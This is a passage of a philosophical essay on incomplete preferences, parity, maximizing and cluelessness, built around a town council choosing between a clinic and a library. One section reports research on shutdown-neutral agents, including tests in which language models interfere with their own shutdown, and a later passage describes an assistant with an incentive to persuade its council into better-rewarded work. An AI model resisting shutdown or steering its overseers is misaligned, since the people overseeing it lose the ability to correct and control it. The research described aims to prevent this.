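We have to either deny line 1, 3 or 4, which describe what the councillors think, or give up one of the axioms. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains that economists have built theories that drop one axiom and theories that drop the other, though the people in its experiment departed from both together.

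The usual reason for keeping transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leave it worse off at the end. If an agent's preferences formed the same cycle as the votes on the town's three goods, and it held a contract for the theatre, it would pay €100 to switch to the library, another €100 to switch to the clinic, and another €100 to switch back to the theatre. It would then have its original contract and €300 less. So most philosophers who accept lines 1, 3 and 4 give up completeness instead.

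### What the hesitation could mean

The councillors might not know which building is better. If one is much better but nobody can tell which, a garden would not settle the matter, even though a definite ranking exists. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that ignorance does not explain the central cases. In her clearest example, from 2002, someone finds that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still does not taste better than the coffee. She can hardly be ignorant of how the drinks taste to her. The town's choice is different because nobody knows how many residents would use either building, so some of the council's hesitation probably comes from ignorance, which a survey would reduce.

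A second possibility is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald, and adding one hair to a borderline case doesn't settle it. It may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that the clinic is better than the library, and a garden may be too small a change to make it definite. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument fails to distinguish such vagueness from incomparability.

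John Broome went further in a 1997 essay, arguing that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. A row of possible libraries, from dreadful to magnificent, illustrates the argument. The clinic is better than the dreadful ones and worse than the magnificent ones. If it is definitely neither better nor worse than those in between, the border of this middle zone is presumably vague. For some fairly poor library, it will then be unclear whether the clinic is better, but plainly false that the library is better. Broome thinks that the clinic has the advantage in such a case and must therefore be better, which contradicts the claim that this was unclear. So either the zone has sharp borders, which is hard to believe, or vagueness fills the whole zone.

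The weak point is Broome's principle that an advantage of this kind makes the clinic better. A councillor could accept that there is more to be said for the clinic than for that library, and still find it unclear whether the clinic is better. Mozaffar Qizilbash, who defends parity in *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness*, thinks Broome's worry is not decisive and that similar worries arise for his own view.

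In the remaining explanations, neither building is better and the two are not equal. They are either incomparable or, if Chang is right, on a par. Chang uses the row of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo to argue that such things are comparable. In *Heaps and Chains* (2014), Elson replies that her argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", and that her defence blocks only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine it. Her case for parity is therefore weaker than the case against equality, which relies only on the garden example.

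The objection to a single reward depends little on which of the last three explanations is right. If the comparison is vague, or the buildings are incomparable or on a par, no definite fact makes the clinic better, so the reward model's gap of 0.3 does not match one. The gap could be an estimate of something real only if the explanation were ignorance.

### Choosing with a set of utility functions

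Some economists defend completeness on the grounds that people do eventually choose. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) answers that a comparison can stay unresolved for many reasons, including indistinct options and too little time, and that a theory of people's tastes should allow for this even if a theory of consistent choice does not. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes a passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves asked readers to accept complete preferences only "for the moment".

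Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the utility axioms. He showed in 1962 that without it, a utility function can still assign P a higher number than Q whenever the agent prefers P to Q, but a higher number no longer implies a preference.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a fuller account in 2004. They kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and proved that such preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions. The agent likes P at least as much as Q exactly when P's expected utility is at least as high as Q's under every function in the set. If P's is higher under one function and Q's is higher under another, the agent cannot rank P and Q.

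The table gives invented numbers for a council with two functions, the first of which gives more weight to health and the second to learning. The shared building contains a small surgery and a reading room.

| Option | Health-minded function | Learning-minded function |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 2 |
| Library | 2 | 10 |
| Library with garden | 3 | 11 |
| Shared building | 5 | 5 |
| Empty site | 0 | 0 |

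The library with the garden scores higher than the plain library on both functions, so the council prefers it. The clinic scores higher than either library on the first function and lower on the second, so the council has no preference between the clinic and the library, with or without the garden. Lines 1, 3 and 4 of the argument therefore all hold without contradiction.

The council can still decide some gambles. A 10 per cent chance of the clinic, with an empty site otherwise, has expected utilities of 1 and 0.2 on the two functions. The library for certain has utilities of 2 and 10, so the council prefers it. Once the clinic's chance passes 20 per cent, the gamble has the higher expected utility on the first function, so the council no longer prefers the library.

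The same example also shows a drawback. A coin toss between the clinic and the library has an expected utility of 6 on both functions, so the council prefers it to the shared building, which has 5 on both. But the council prefers neither the clinic nor the library to the shared building, so however the coin lands, it will have given up the shared building for one it does not prefer.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves a general conflict between negative dominance and the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Negative dominance is the principle that an agent prefers lottery P to lottery Q only if it prefers some possible outcome of P to some possible outcome of Q. The paper keeps negative dominance and rejects independence. Someone who agrees cannot drop completeness and keep the rest of expected utility theory.

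### Trading a better library for a worse one

Incomplete preferences also seem to expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose the town's agent holds a contract for the library with the garden, and a builder offers to exchange it for a contract for the clinic. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. Another builder then offers the plain library in exchange for the clinic, and the agent may accept for the same reason. It now has the plain library, although it could have kept the one with the garden by refusing both trades.

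This money pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences, because an agent with cyclic preferences wants to make each trade. Here the agent has no reason to make either trade and might well refuse. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends the standard axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), thinks the mere possibility of making both trades counts against the agent's preferences, because rational preferences should not allow an agent to end up with something worse than it could have kept.

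Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replied in 2023 that the agent needs only one more rule, which is never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the garden for the clinic then refuses the plain library and keeps the clinic, which is not worse than what it started with. Sami Petersen worked out a formal version that year, in which the agent discards any plan that leads to a worse result than another plan open to it at the start. He also argued that following the rule does not make the agent's preferences complete.

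Gustafsson holds that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on what it can still get. His argument depends on this principle, which excludes such rules. Suppose two agents with the same preferences each hold the clinic contract and are considering the plain library. One gave up the garden last week and the other never had it. Thornley's rule forbids the first to make the exchange but permits the second to, although neither can now get the garden.

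That does look odd, but it is hard to see what harm it does. The money pump was supposed to show that agents with incomplete preferences lose out, and an agent that follows the rule does not. If defending completeness requires a principle that agents can break without losing anything, then the threat of losing money is no longer what supports completeness. Similarly, Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) that the pressure to avoid such losses gives no good reason to expect advanced AI systems to act as if they maximize expected utility.

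The rule requires memory. If the town's agent is a language model that keeps no record of the garden between sessions, it could make both exchanges. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that avoids this problem. As *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes it, the agent leaves its default option only for something it prefers, so the agent with the garden would never exchange it for the clinic. The drawback is that what the town builds would then depend on which contract the agent happened to hold first.

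### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Thornley wants developers to give AI agents incomplete preferences so that the agents do not resist being switched off. An agent with almost any goal can usually achieve more of it by continuing to run. Thornley asks for agents that shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, do not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

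He has a theorem about why this is difficult, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticizes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The theorem has six assumptions, which include transitivity but not completeness. Two others are that the agent plans by working out what it would later choose, and that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself. It follows that the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get when the button is not pressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects to get when the button is pressed.

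The small-improvement argument shows why making an agent indifferent between a short run and a long run would not keep it from preferring to stay switched on. Suppose the agent collects coins and is indifferent between a short run with 2 coins and a long run with 4. It prefers a long run with 5 coins to a long run with 4, so by transitivity it also prefers the long run with 5 to the short run with 2, which gives it a reason to stay switched on. If the agent instead had no preference between the first two runs without being indifferent, it could still have no preference after the extra coin was added, as happened with the garden.

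Thornley therefore proposes that agents should have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers 5 coins to 4 in a long run and 2 to 1 in a short run, but has no preference between any long run and any short one. He argues that, given some further conditions, such an agent will never give up anything it values to make a later shutdown more likely.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first trained simple agents of this kind to move around small grids and collect coins. A shutdown-delay button on the grid lengthened the run. Each agent played the same grid many times in a series, and the reward for picking up a coin was

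λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of possible lengths. The agent has already chosen this length n times, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The exponent compares n with the number of times the agent would have chosen this length if it had chosen every length equally often.

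When λ is 0.8 and there are two possible lengths, an agent that chose the long run in the first two rounds can earn at most 0.8 by choosing it again in the third, but up to 1.25 by choosing the short run. Repetition lowers the reward, so the agent does best by choosing each length equally often and collecting as many coins as it can in each.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard algorithms to train larger neural networks with this reward, then tested them on grids they had not seen. The agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, which measures how evenly they mixed the two lengths. An even mix scores 1, and agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the length they chose, by 11 per cent with one algorithm and 18 per cent with the other. The researchers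 had not expected this, and suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the choice. In their 1,000 test questions, the best long run always offered more coins than the best short one. A model trained with the ordinary reward took the long run every time, while the model trained for neutrality took the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times. The experiment amounts to a small-improvement test on a machine, because an agent with a fixed rate of exchange between coins and time would have taken the larger prizes.

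A newer account of the work on the forum LessWrong, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, covers two larger language models. It adds a harder test of 500 questions in which the model can raise the chance of a later shutdown by giving something up. In an invented example, the model can choose not to interfere, with an even chance of 4 points in a short run or 10 in a long one. Or it can interfere, with a 10 per cent chance of 3 points in a short run and a 90 per cent chance of 9 in a long one. Interfering raises the expected score from 7 to 8.4, but a neutral agent would not do it, because the model gets fewer points whichever length occurs.

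| Result | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of interfering with shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of questions where interfering was the likeliest answer | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The training questions contained no chances of this kind, so the models generalized to some extent. But at a probability of 0.297, Qwen would still interfere in about three cases out of ten if its answers were sampled from its probabilities. The Llama model also generalized too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even where doing so lost no points or brought more points in both lengths.

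Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents forgo large gains. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, in which the agent can reach another coin. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, and would still press it only half the time if the extra steps would bring a hundred coins. The gains of 11 and 18 per cent do not answer this objection, because they measure performance relative to the run length the agent chose. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They expect that agents meeting a stronger condition would behave like maximizers that are certain they cannot affect when they shut down, but have not yet tested this.

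Thorstad also doubts that the theorem describes the dangerous cases. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it finds in the street but drops it when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if people ask it to, particularly if it takes the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. This would require the agent to care at least a little about what people want. Thornley designed his proposal as a backstop for agents whose other goals have gone wrong, and those agents might not care what people want.

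These agents have gaps in their preferences between lengths of time, not between health and knowledge, but they bear on what a single reward can do. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan concluded that a reward can encode only goals without incomparable options. Thornley's reward is a single number that ranks whole series of runs completely, with even mixtures of long and short runs at the top. Yet it produces an agent that consistently favours neither in any one choice between a long run and a short one, because the reward depends on what the agent chose before.

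A developer could train the town's agent in the same way, so that it proposed the clinic half the time and the library half the time. The researchers define lacking a preference as choosing at random, which is reasonable because they can observe and reward random choice. But a council that cannot rank two buildings may not want its agent to choose between them at random.

### Machines that hand back hard choices

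Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, argued against complete rankings in AI before these experiments began. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), he started from proofs in population ethics that several attractive principles together require a cycle, in which each outcome is better than the next and the last is better than the first. He recommended that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

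He also proved that designers must leave more than one comparison open. Suppose that three principles require the clinic to be at least as good as the library, the library at least as good as the theatre, and the theatre better than the clinic. If a designer keeps the first two rankings, transitivity makes the clinic at least as good as the theatre, so the designer cannot leave only that pair unranked.

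Eckersley argued that learning from human feedback does not avoid the problem if the resulting network still ranks all options in a single order. An annotator who declines to pick a winner may be torn between objectives that cannot be traded off, but developers record her answer as ignorance or a near tie. Eckersley was less sure what an agent should do when it cannot rank its options. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal, or do research to break the tie, but he called none of these ideal.

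Chang offers an answer in *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter in David Edmonds's collection *AI Morality* (2024). She accepts that machines will make choices for people, and points out that algorithms already decide what news people read and whether they get a mortgage. She wants machines to recognize when options are on a par and to bring people into those decisions.

She separates parity from its rivals because the distinction affects how people should choose. She thinks people may flip a coin if they are uncertain which option is better. They may also flip a coin if the options are incomparable, because reasons then cannot guide the choice. If the comparison is vague, they may sharpen the vague word however they like. But she thinks that when options are on a par, how they compare never permits a coin toss. People should instead commit themselves to one option, and so help to make it the right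 one for them. If she is right, an agent that randomizes between the clinic and the library would be making a mistake, even though neither building is better.

Other philosophers may doubt that the coin toss marks such a clear line. Uncertainty is an especially doubtful case, since a council that does not know which building is better should often try to find out. But her design does not depend on the doctrine. The council has more authority than the agent to choose between the buildings, whether they are on a par, incomparable or only vaguely comparable, and the agent can return the choice to the council without knowing which of these is true.

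Chang leads an Oxford project to build such systems with the roboticist Nick Hawes and others, funded by a British government grant for AI safety. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a recruitment system that applies a committee's criteria until it meets two candidates who are on a par. It then asks the committee which values matter most in this case, and the answer changes both the decision and how the system ranks later candidates. The project lasts one year and uses toy models, but Chang's ambitions are larger. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she says that ethics, law and economics all rest on the false assumption that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another.

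Updating the system after each answer could undo some of the benefit. Suppose the council picks the clinic this year because the only local doctor has just retired. If the agent treats that choice as a general weight for health, it may build a second clinic next year without asking, though the council may have committed itself only to the first. A careful version of the system would have to ask how far each commitment extends.

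Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) share Chang's view that a robot can often compare apples and oranges if its designers specify the respect in which to compare them. But they argue that parity is harder for robots to handle than the alternatives are, and that robots cannot use Chang's remedy of commitment. A robot can toss a coin, but it is doubtful that it can commit itself to anything. This supports handing the choice back to a human.

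The system first has to identify a choice as hard. Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, argues that current methods for balancing several objectives cannot do this, and regards using an ensemble, a group of models in place of one, as the most promising solution. An agent could then treat the clinic as better only if every model in the group scored it higher, the rule Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok derived for sets of utility functions.

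Five reward models trained on different samples of the same annotators' judgments will differ most where the data are thin, so their disagreement may only mean that the annotators have compared few plans for clinics and libraries. With enough data, the models would converge on the same gap of 0.3, and the agent would stop asking. To preserve disagreement about priorities, the developers would have to train each model on the judgments of people with different priorities, for example one on residents who put health first and another on residents who put learning first.

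## Whether practical reason requires maximizing

When an AI agent hands a hard choice back to the council, the councillors may find that no building is best. Finnis and the economist Amartya Sen both think the councillors can still choose reasonably, though Sen would call this a kind of maximizing.

### Optimal and maximal options

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes between optimal and maximal options. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better. If a council can rank every pair of buildings, its maximal options are also optimal. But if it cannot rank the clinic against the library, with or without a reading garden, an option can be maximal without being optimal.

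| Option | At least as good as both others? | Is another option better? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | No, the council cannot rank it against either library | No |
| Library with garden | No, the council cannot rank it against the clinic | No |
| Plain library | No, it is worse than the library with the garden | Yes, the library with the garden |

None of the three is optimal, but the clinic and the library with the garden are both maximal.

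A finite list of options always contains a maximal one if the preferences have no cycle. We can start with any option and keep moving to a better one while there is one. Without a cycle we never return to an earlier option, so the search must stop, and it stops at a maximal option. When we compared the town's buildings by which did better on most of the three goods, every building lost to another, so none was maximal.

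Sen stresses that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. In his version of Buridan's ass, the donkey starved between two haystacks because it could not rank them. Neither haystack was optimal, but both were maximal and starving was not. Similarly, a council that waited for an optimal building until its grant expired would be left with an empty site, which it likes less than any of the buildings.

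Sen's rule gives good results only if the ranking it starts from is good. In the lecture slides *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray imagines someone who prefers one prize to another but cannot rank saving a human life against either. Saving the life and winning the better prize are then both maximal, so Sen's rule permits taking the better prize instead of saving the life. Finnis can object by appealing to the Golden Rule, as George did in the case of the golfer and the drowning child.

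### Nine requirements

The Golden Rule belongs to a longer list. In 1980 Finnis set out nine requirements of practical reasonableness:

- Have a coherent plan of life, made of general commitments such as a profession or a marriage.
- Do not arbitrarily ignore, discount or exaggerate any basic good.
- Do not arbitrarily prefer some persons to others.
- Keep some detachment from particular projects, so that the failure of one would not drain life of meaning.
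- Do not abandon commitments lightly, and look for better ways of carrying them out.
- Pursue definite goals efficiently.
- Do not choose directly against a basic good.
- Favour the common good of one's communities.
- Follow one's conscience.

Finnis thinks that each requirement of practical reasonableness can look like the whole of morality to someone who attends only to it, and that consequentialists have made this mistake with efficiency. A maximizing agent is narrow in the same way. The town's agent would look for the cheapest way to get its clinic, but nothing in its reward corresponds to detachment, which Finnis recommends as a guard against fanaticism.

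Under the second requirement, the council may reasonably favour one good. Finnis says that a commitment is rational if it is based on a person's capacities, circumstances and even tastes, and unreasonable if it is based on devaluing a basic good. The town may therefore build the clinic because its only doctor has retired, but not because the councillors think reading is worthless.

Finnis writes that there are many ways of going wrong, but that most situations also offer several incompatible options that are not wrong. Sen's rule can also allow several options, but Finnis would reject some of them. For example, even if lying to get the old man's land led to the best building in town, and no other plan were better overall, Finnis would still exclude it.

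### The ten-mile-an-hour limit

The requirements leave much undecided. On Finnis's account, a person applying the Golden Rule settles what remains by her feelings about which burdens are too great. He calls this a "pre-moral commensuration". Reason does not produce it, but she can then check rationally whether she holds other people to the same standard.

When reason leaves a choice open, a community makes the decision, as when its custom and law allow driving at more than ten miles an hour. Finnis thinks reason required neither that decision nor a ten-mile-an-hour limit.

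After the decision, reason gives much more guidance. Finnis imagines a motorist who drives at 60, is hit by another car, and claims that the other driver was negligent simply because he was driving faster than ten. This motorist is unreasonable, as is anyone who enjoys the benefits of the traffic rules and refuses the burdens.

Finnis calls the choice of speed limit "under-determined", but not wholly unguided by reason. Bodily life always counts as a reason. Human reaction times, the effects of a collision on the body, and consistency with the other dangers the community tolerates also matter. For example, a town that closed its playground because of a few sprained ankles would have trouble defending fast traffic past the school.

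The example works well for moderate speed limits, but it is less clear what Finnis can say about a town that let people drive 100 miles an hour on a street full of children. He could ask whether the drivers would accept that risk to their own children. If they sincerely would, he faces the same difficulty as with the golfer who would rather drown than have anyone abandon a round to save him.

### Satisficing

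Other critics of maximizing accept that one option can be better overall but deny that people must choose it. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually satisfice, meaning that they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. A homeowner might decide to accept the first offer above €300,000 instead of waiting for a higher one. Simon reasoned that people lack the time, information and computing power to find the best option.

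A maximizer can accept much of this, since stopping a search early may be the best policy once the time and effort of searching are counted. Simon replied that people do not know enough to work out the ideal moment to stop.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote argued that a person may reasonably turn down something better even when it is readily available and she would give up nothing to have it. Someone who has had a good lunch, for example, might decline a snack she would enjoy simply because she is already content.

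The standard objection is that Slote permits people to choose the worse option for no reason. In the earlier council example, the plain library scored 2 and 10 on the two utility functions, and the library with the garden scored 3 and 11. If the council considered 2 on each function good enough, Slote would permit it to choose the plain library, although the garden was free and every councillor thought it an improvement. If the councillors have a reason to reject the garden, such as the work of weeding, then it was not a pure improvement and they do not need Slote's principle. Without such a reason, it is hard to see what makes their choice reasonable.

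Slote's snack example seems to appeal because being content with what one has is valuable, but a maximizer can count that as a good too. This objection looks sound against Slote but does not apply to Simon, whose homeowner never turns down a better offer that is available. Designers of AI agents may also have a reason not to aim for the highest score, because the score may be wrong. Quantilizers apply this idea by choosing at random from a top fraction of the options.

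### Whether choosing a maximal option is arbitrary

The council has a reason to build the clinic, for the sake of health, and a reason to build the library with the garden, for the sake of knowledge. It has no decisive reason to build one *rather than* the other. Choosing between them is therefore arbitrary, but in a milder way than choosing the plain library, which the councillors have a reason not to choose.

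Finnis adds that a choice can create reasons. When the majority of a highest court settles a hard case, he says, its answer becomes the right one for the whole legal system, even though no argument had shown it to be right before the vote. Likewise, a council that commits itself to health has a reason next year to staff the clinic properly before starting something new. A council that chose by tossing a coin has less reason to continue with its choice, and if it keeps switching, a series of trades may leave it with something worse than it could have had, as in a money pump.

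Arbitrary choices cause more trouble when a machine learns from them. An annotator who cannot rank two building plans might pick the one with the clearer layout. If a system treated her pick as a judgment about health and knowledge, it would learn a relative weighting of the two that she never held.

### Redescribing commitments as maximizing

A defender of maximizing may say that an agent who keeps commitments is maximizing, once we describe the outcomes fully. Sen gives the example of a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host sent her to the most comfortable chair, but who will not rush to take it herself. Her preferences look inconsistent only if we leave out how she came to sit in the chair. Similarly, a council that builds the clinic it promised, although the library now looks more attractive, may prefer keeping its promise to breaking it.

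Redescribing behaviour as maximizing a utility function proves little, because it is so easy to do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other explains the behaviour perfectly, but it gives us no way to predict what the person will buy next.

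Rules are harder to imitate with a single reward. Finnis forbids one lie today even if it would prevent two tomorrow. Suppose an agent is penalized 100 for each lie and has a discount factor of 0.9. Lying today scores −100 and the two lies tomorrow score −180, so the agent lies today. With a discount factor of 0.4, the two lies tomorrow score only −80, so the agent refuses. But if refusing would lead to three lies tomorrow, the score would be −120, and the agent would lie today. We can keep adjusting the numbers to match Finnis's verdicts, but we need his rule to work out what those verdicts are.

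No single utility function can represent which choices the council considers permissible. The council would accept either the clinic or the plain library, and either the clinic or the library with the garden, but never the plain library when the one with the garden is available. If permitted pairs are ties, the clinic must score the same as both libraries while the libraries score differently, which is impossible. The buildings the council actually puts up may still fit a utility function, because it builds only one at a time, so an observer could credit it with a ranking it does not have.

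### Expected utility as a norm for AI agents

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton reject the assumption, made by many AI alignment researchers, that any sufficiently advanced AI system will act as if it maximizes expected utility, so that the task is to give it the right utility function. They use Thornley's and Petersen's replies to the money pump to argue that rationality does not require complete preferences. They also note that many decision theorists ask only that an agent's preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the gaps could be filled in without breaking the other axioms. The council passes this test, since it could rank the clinic above both libraries.

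Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that for many utility functions, no agent could compute the best choice in a reasonable time. This is a good reason to doubt that real systems will be perfect maximizers, but a weaker reason to reject maximizing as an ideal, because an agent can aim at a standard it will never fully meet. Finnis made the same distinction when he called consequentialism senseless and not merely unworkable.

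They also complain that expected utility theory constrains behavior too little, since even an agent that does nothing maximizes some utility function. This is in tension with their warning that utility maximizers tend to seek power and avoid shutdown. If every agent is a maximizer under some description, maximizing cannot be dangerous in itself. They acknowledge that the results about power-seeking need extra assumptions, such as goals with no time limit, and can reply on that basis.

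Their deepest objection is that the theory does not determine which preferences to have. A government can use it to pursue its aims consistently, but not to decide whether it may give up equality for efficiency.

They do not reject scalar rewards everywhere. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, so one number can represent what they want. The difficulty comes with general assistants that move between tasks. A developer might give such an assistant a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state s and the context c, such as the current instruction. If the assistant cares about the total over time, it maximizes

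U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

If a council's AI assistant can earn a reward of 9 a day for bookkeeping and 6 for planning buildings (invented figures), it has an incentive to persuade the council to give it more bookkeeping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should have complete preferences within any fixed schedule of contexts but no preference between schedules. This extends Thornley's proposal about shutdown, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences at scale.

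"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes a three-stage model of human choice: evaluate the options by each value separately, put the values on a common scale where possible, then decide. The middle stage resembles Finnis's adoption of commitments, and it may leave some options unranked. For AI systems, the paper recommends standards suited to each system's social role and negotiated by the people affected. The town's agent might follow the standards of a good town clerk. This answers the complaint that nobody with authority chose the weights, but someone must still choose them, because a clerk's duties to be quick, thorough and impartial can conflict.

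Later work has mostly extended their criticism of preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes AI research for relying on an idealized rational agent instead of a deep understanding of human values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for "thick" models of value. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term, a thick concept such as health or humour both describes and evaluates, whereas a preference only orders two options. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through dealing with AI systems, so their preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. If the council came to want a library after months of advice from its agent, satisfying that preference would not show that the agent had respected the council's judgment.

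*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), by contrast, defends axioms as targets for AI systems. People often have cyclic preferences although they agree that preferences should be transitive, so a system that copied their choices would copy their mistakes. This is a good argument for building in transitivity, but it depends on people accepting the axiom when they think about it. There is no such agreement about completeness, and a system with transitive preferences can still leave the clinic and the library unranked.

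## Ignorance of long-run consequences

The council may also fail to rank the clinic and the library because it cannot foresee everything that either building will lead to. Some critics raise this as a separate objection to consequentialism. If the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, they say, then nobody ever knows which act is right.

### Finnis on endless assessments

Finnis argues in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* that the alternatives are innumerable, so an assessment of them would never end and should never begin. He also argues that every choice has unintended side effects, whose consequences cannot be calculated. For example, someone who commits herself to scholarship fails to save the lives she could have saved as a doctor, and her research on one problem leaves others unsolved. Finnis thinks it is always reasonable to ignore some of these effects, and often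 reasonable to ignore all of them.

The complaint about alternatives is weaker than the one about side effects. People can sometimes find the best of infinitely many options without inspecting each one. For example, a gardener with 40 metres of fence can prove that a square encloses more ground than any other rectangle. A consequentialist can also settle for comparing the plans she has thought of. But the side effects she leaves out might change which plan comes out best.

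### Lenman's bandit

James Lenman developed the point about side effects in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Shiller quotes his best-known example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In southern Germany, around 100 BC, a bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. If Angie was an ancestor of Hitler, then Richard's mercy led to Hitler's crimes.

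The coincidence is more plausible than it sounds. Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places for ancestors of Angie's generation, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places. Shiller infers that most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler.

Trivial acts can have similar effects. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay is enough for a different sperm to fertilize the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of the help.

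MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Many acts affect who will exist later, and the foreseeable consequences of these acts are a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
2. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
3. So if consequentialism is true, it is almost impossible to tell whether such acts are right.
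4. Starting the Holocaust was an act of this kind.
5. But it is not at all hard to tell that Hitler acted wrongly.
6. So consequentialism is false.

Consequentialists might deny the first step by arguing that distant effects fade. G. E. Moore suggested this in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart later compared the effects of an act to ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks this is implausible, since the differences between one child's whole life and another's matter far more than whether one old lady gets help crossing a road.

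Shiller defends a version of Moore's idea that relies on chance. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack doesn't affect which card comes up after a fair shuffle. If history contains enough genuinely random events, sparing Angie may have changed the probability of Hitler's birth without changing the probability that someone much like him would appear. Nobody knows how common such events are.

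A consequentialist also cannot count on good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 unpredictable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good. The total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and with a million effects, about 800. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

### Simple cluelessness

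Greaves denies that this ignorance matters much, because consequentialists can judge acts by their *expected* value instead. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would, and a sensible person gives the two possibilities equal probability. The unforeseeable effects then add nothing to the difference in expected value, which depends only on the help itself. She calls this simple cluelessness.

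Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can produce contradictions. Suppose we know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf. The book is either red or not red, so the principle seems to give a probability of one half that it is red. But if we list ten possible colours, the principle gives one tenth.

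Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be true, even though nobody has yet stated it. Without one, she argues, patients would have no reason to trust what their doctors infer from medical trials, because those inferences start from a neutral probability. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) likewise concludes that giving up the principle would mean giving up all practical rationality, not just consequentialism. This seems a good answer to Lenman. It lets a consequentialist condemn the Holocaust on the evidence available at the time, whatever its effects in a thousand years.

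### Complex cluelessness

Simple cluelessness depends on symmetry between the ways each act could turn out better in the long run. In other cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, we have particular reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count how many deaths of young children the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, because they may have children of their own and because falling child mortality changes how many children parents choose to have. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good, and the effects of population change could outweigh the lives saved. The principle of indifference does not help, because an unresolved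 conflict between different kinds of arguments is no reason to call the two conclusions equally probable.

The town faces a small version of this problem. Suppose, contrary to Finnis, that all goods could be measured in one unit, and that the clinic's immediate benefits come to 10 units and the library's to 8. The clinic would also attract new families. If the town copes with them, the growth adds 20 units, and if the water supply fails, it subtracts 20. Let p be the probability that the town copes. The clinic's expected value is

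10 + 20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 10

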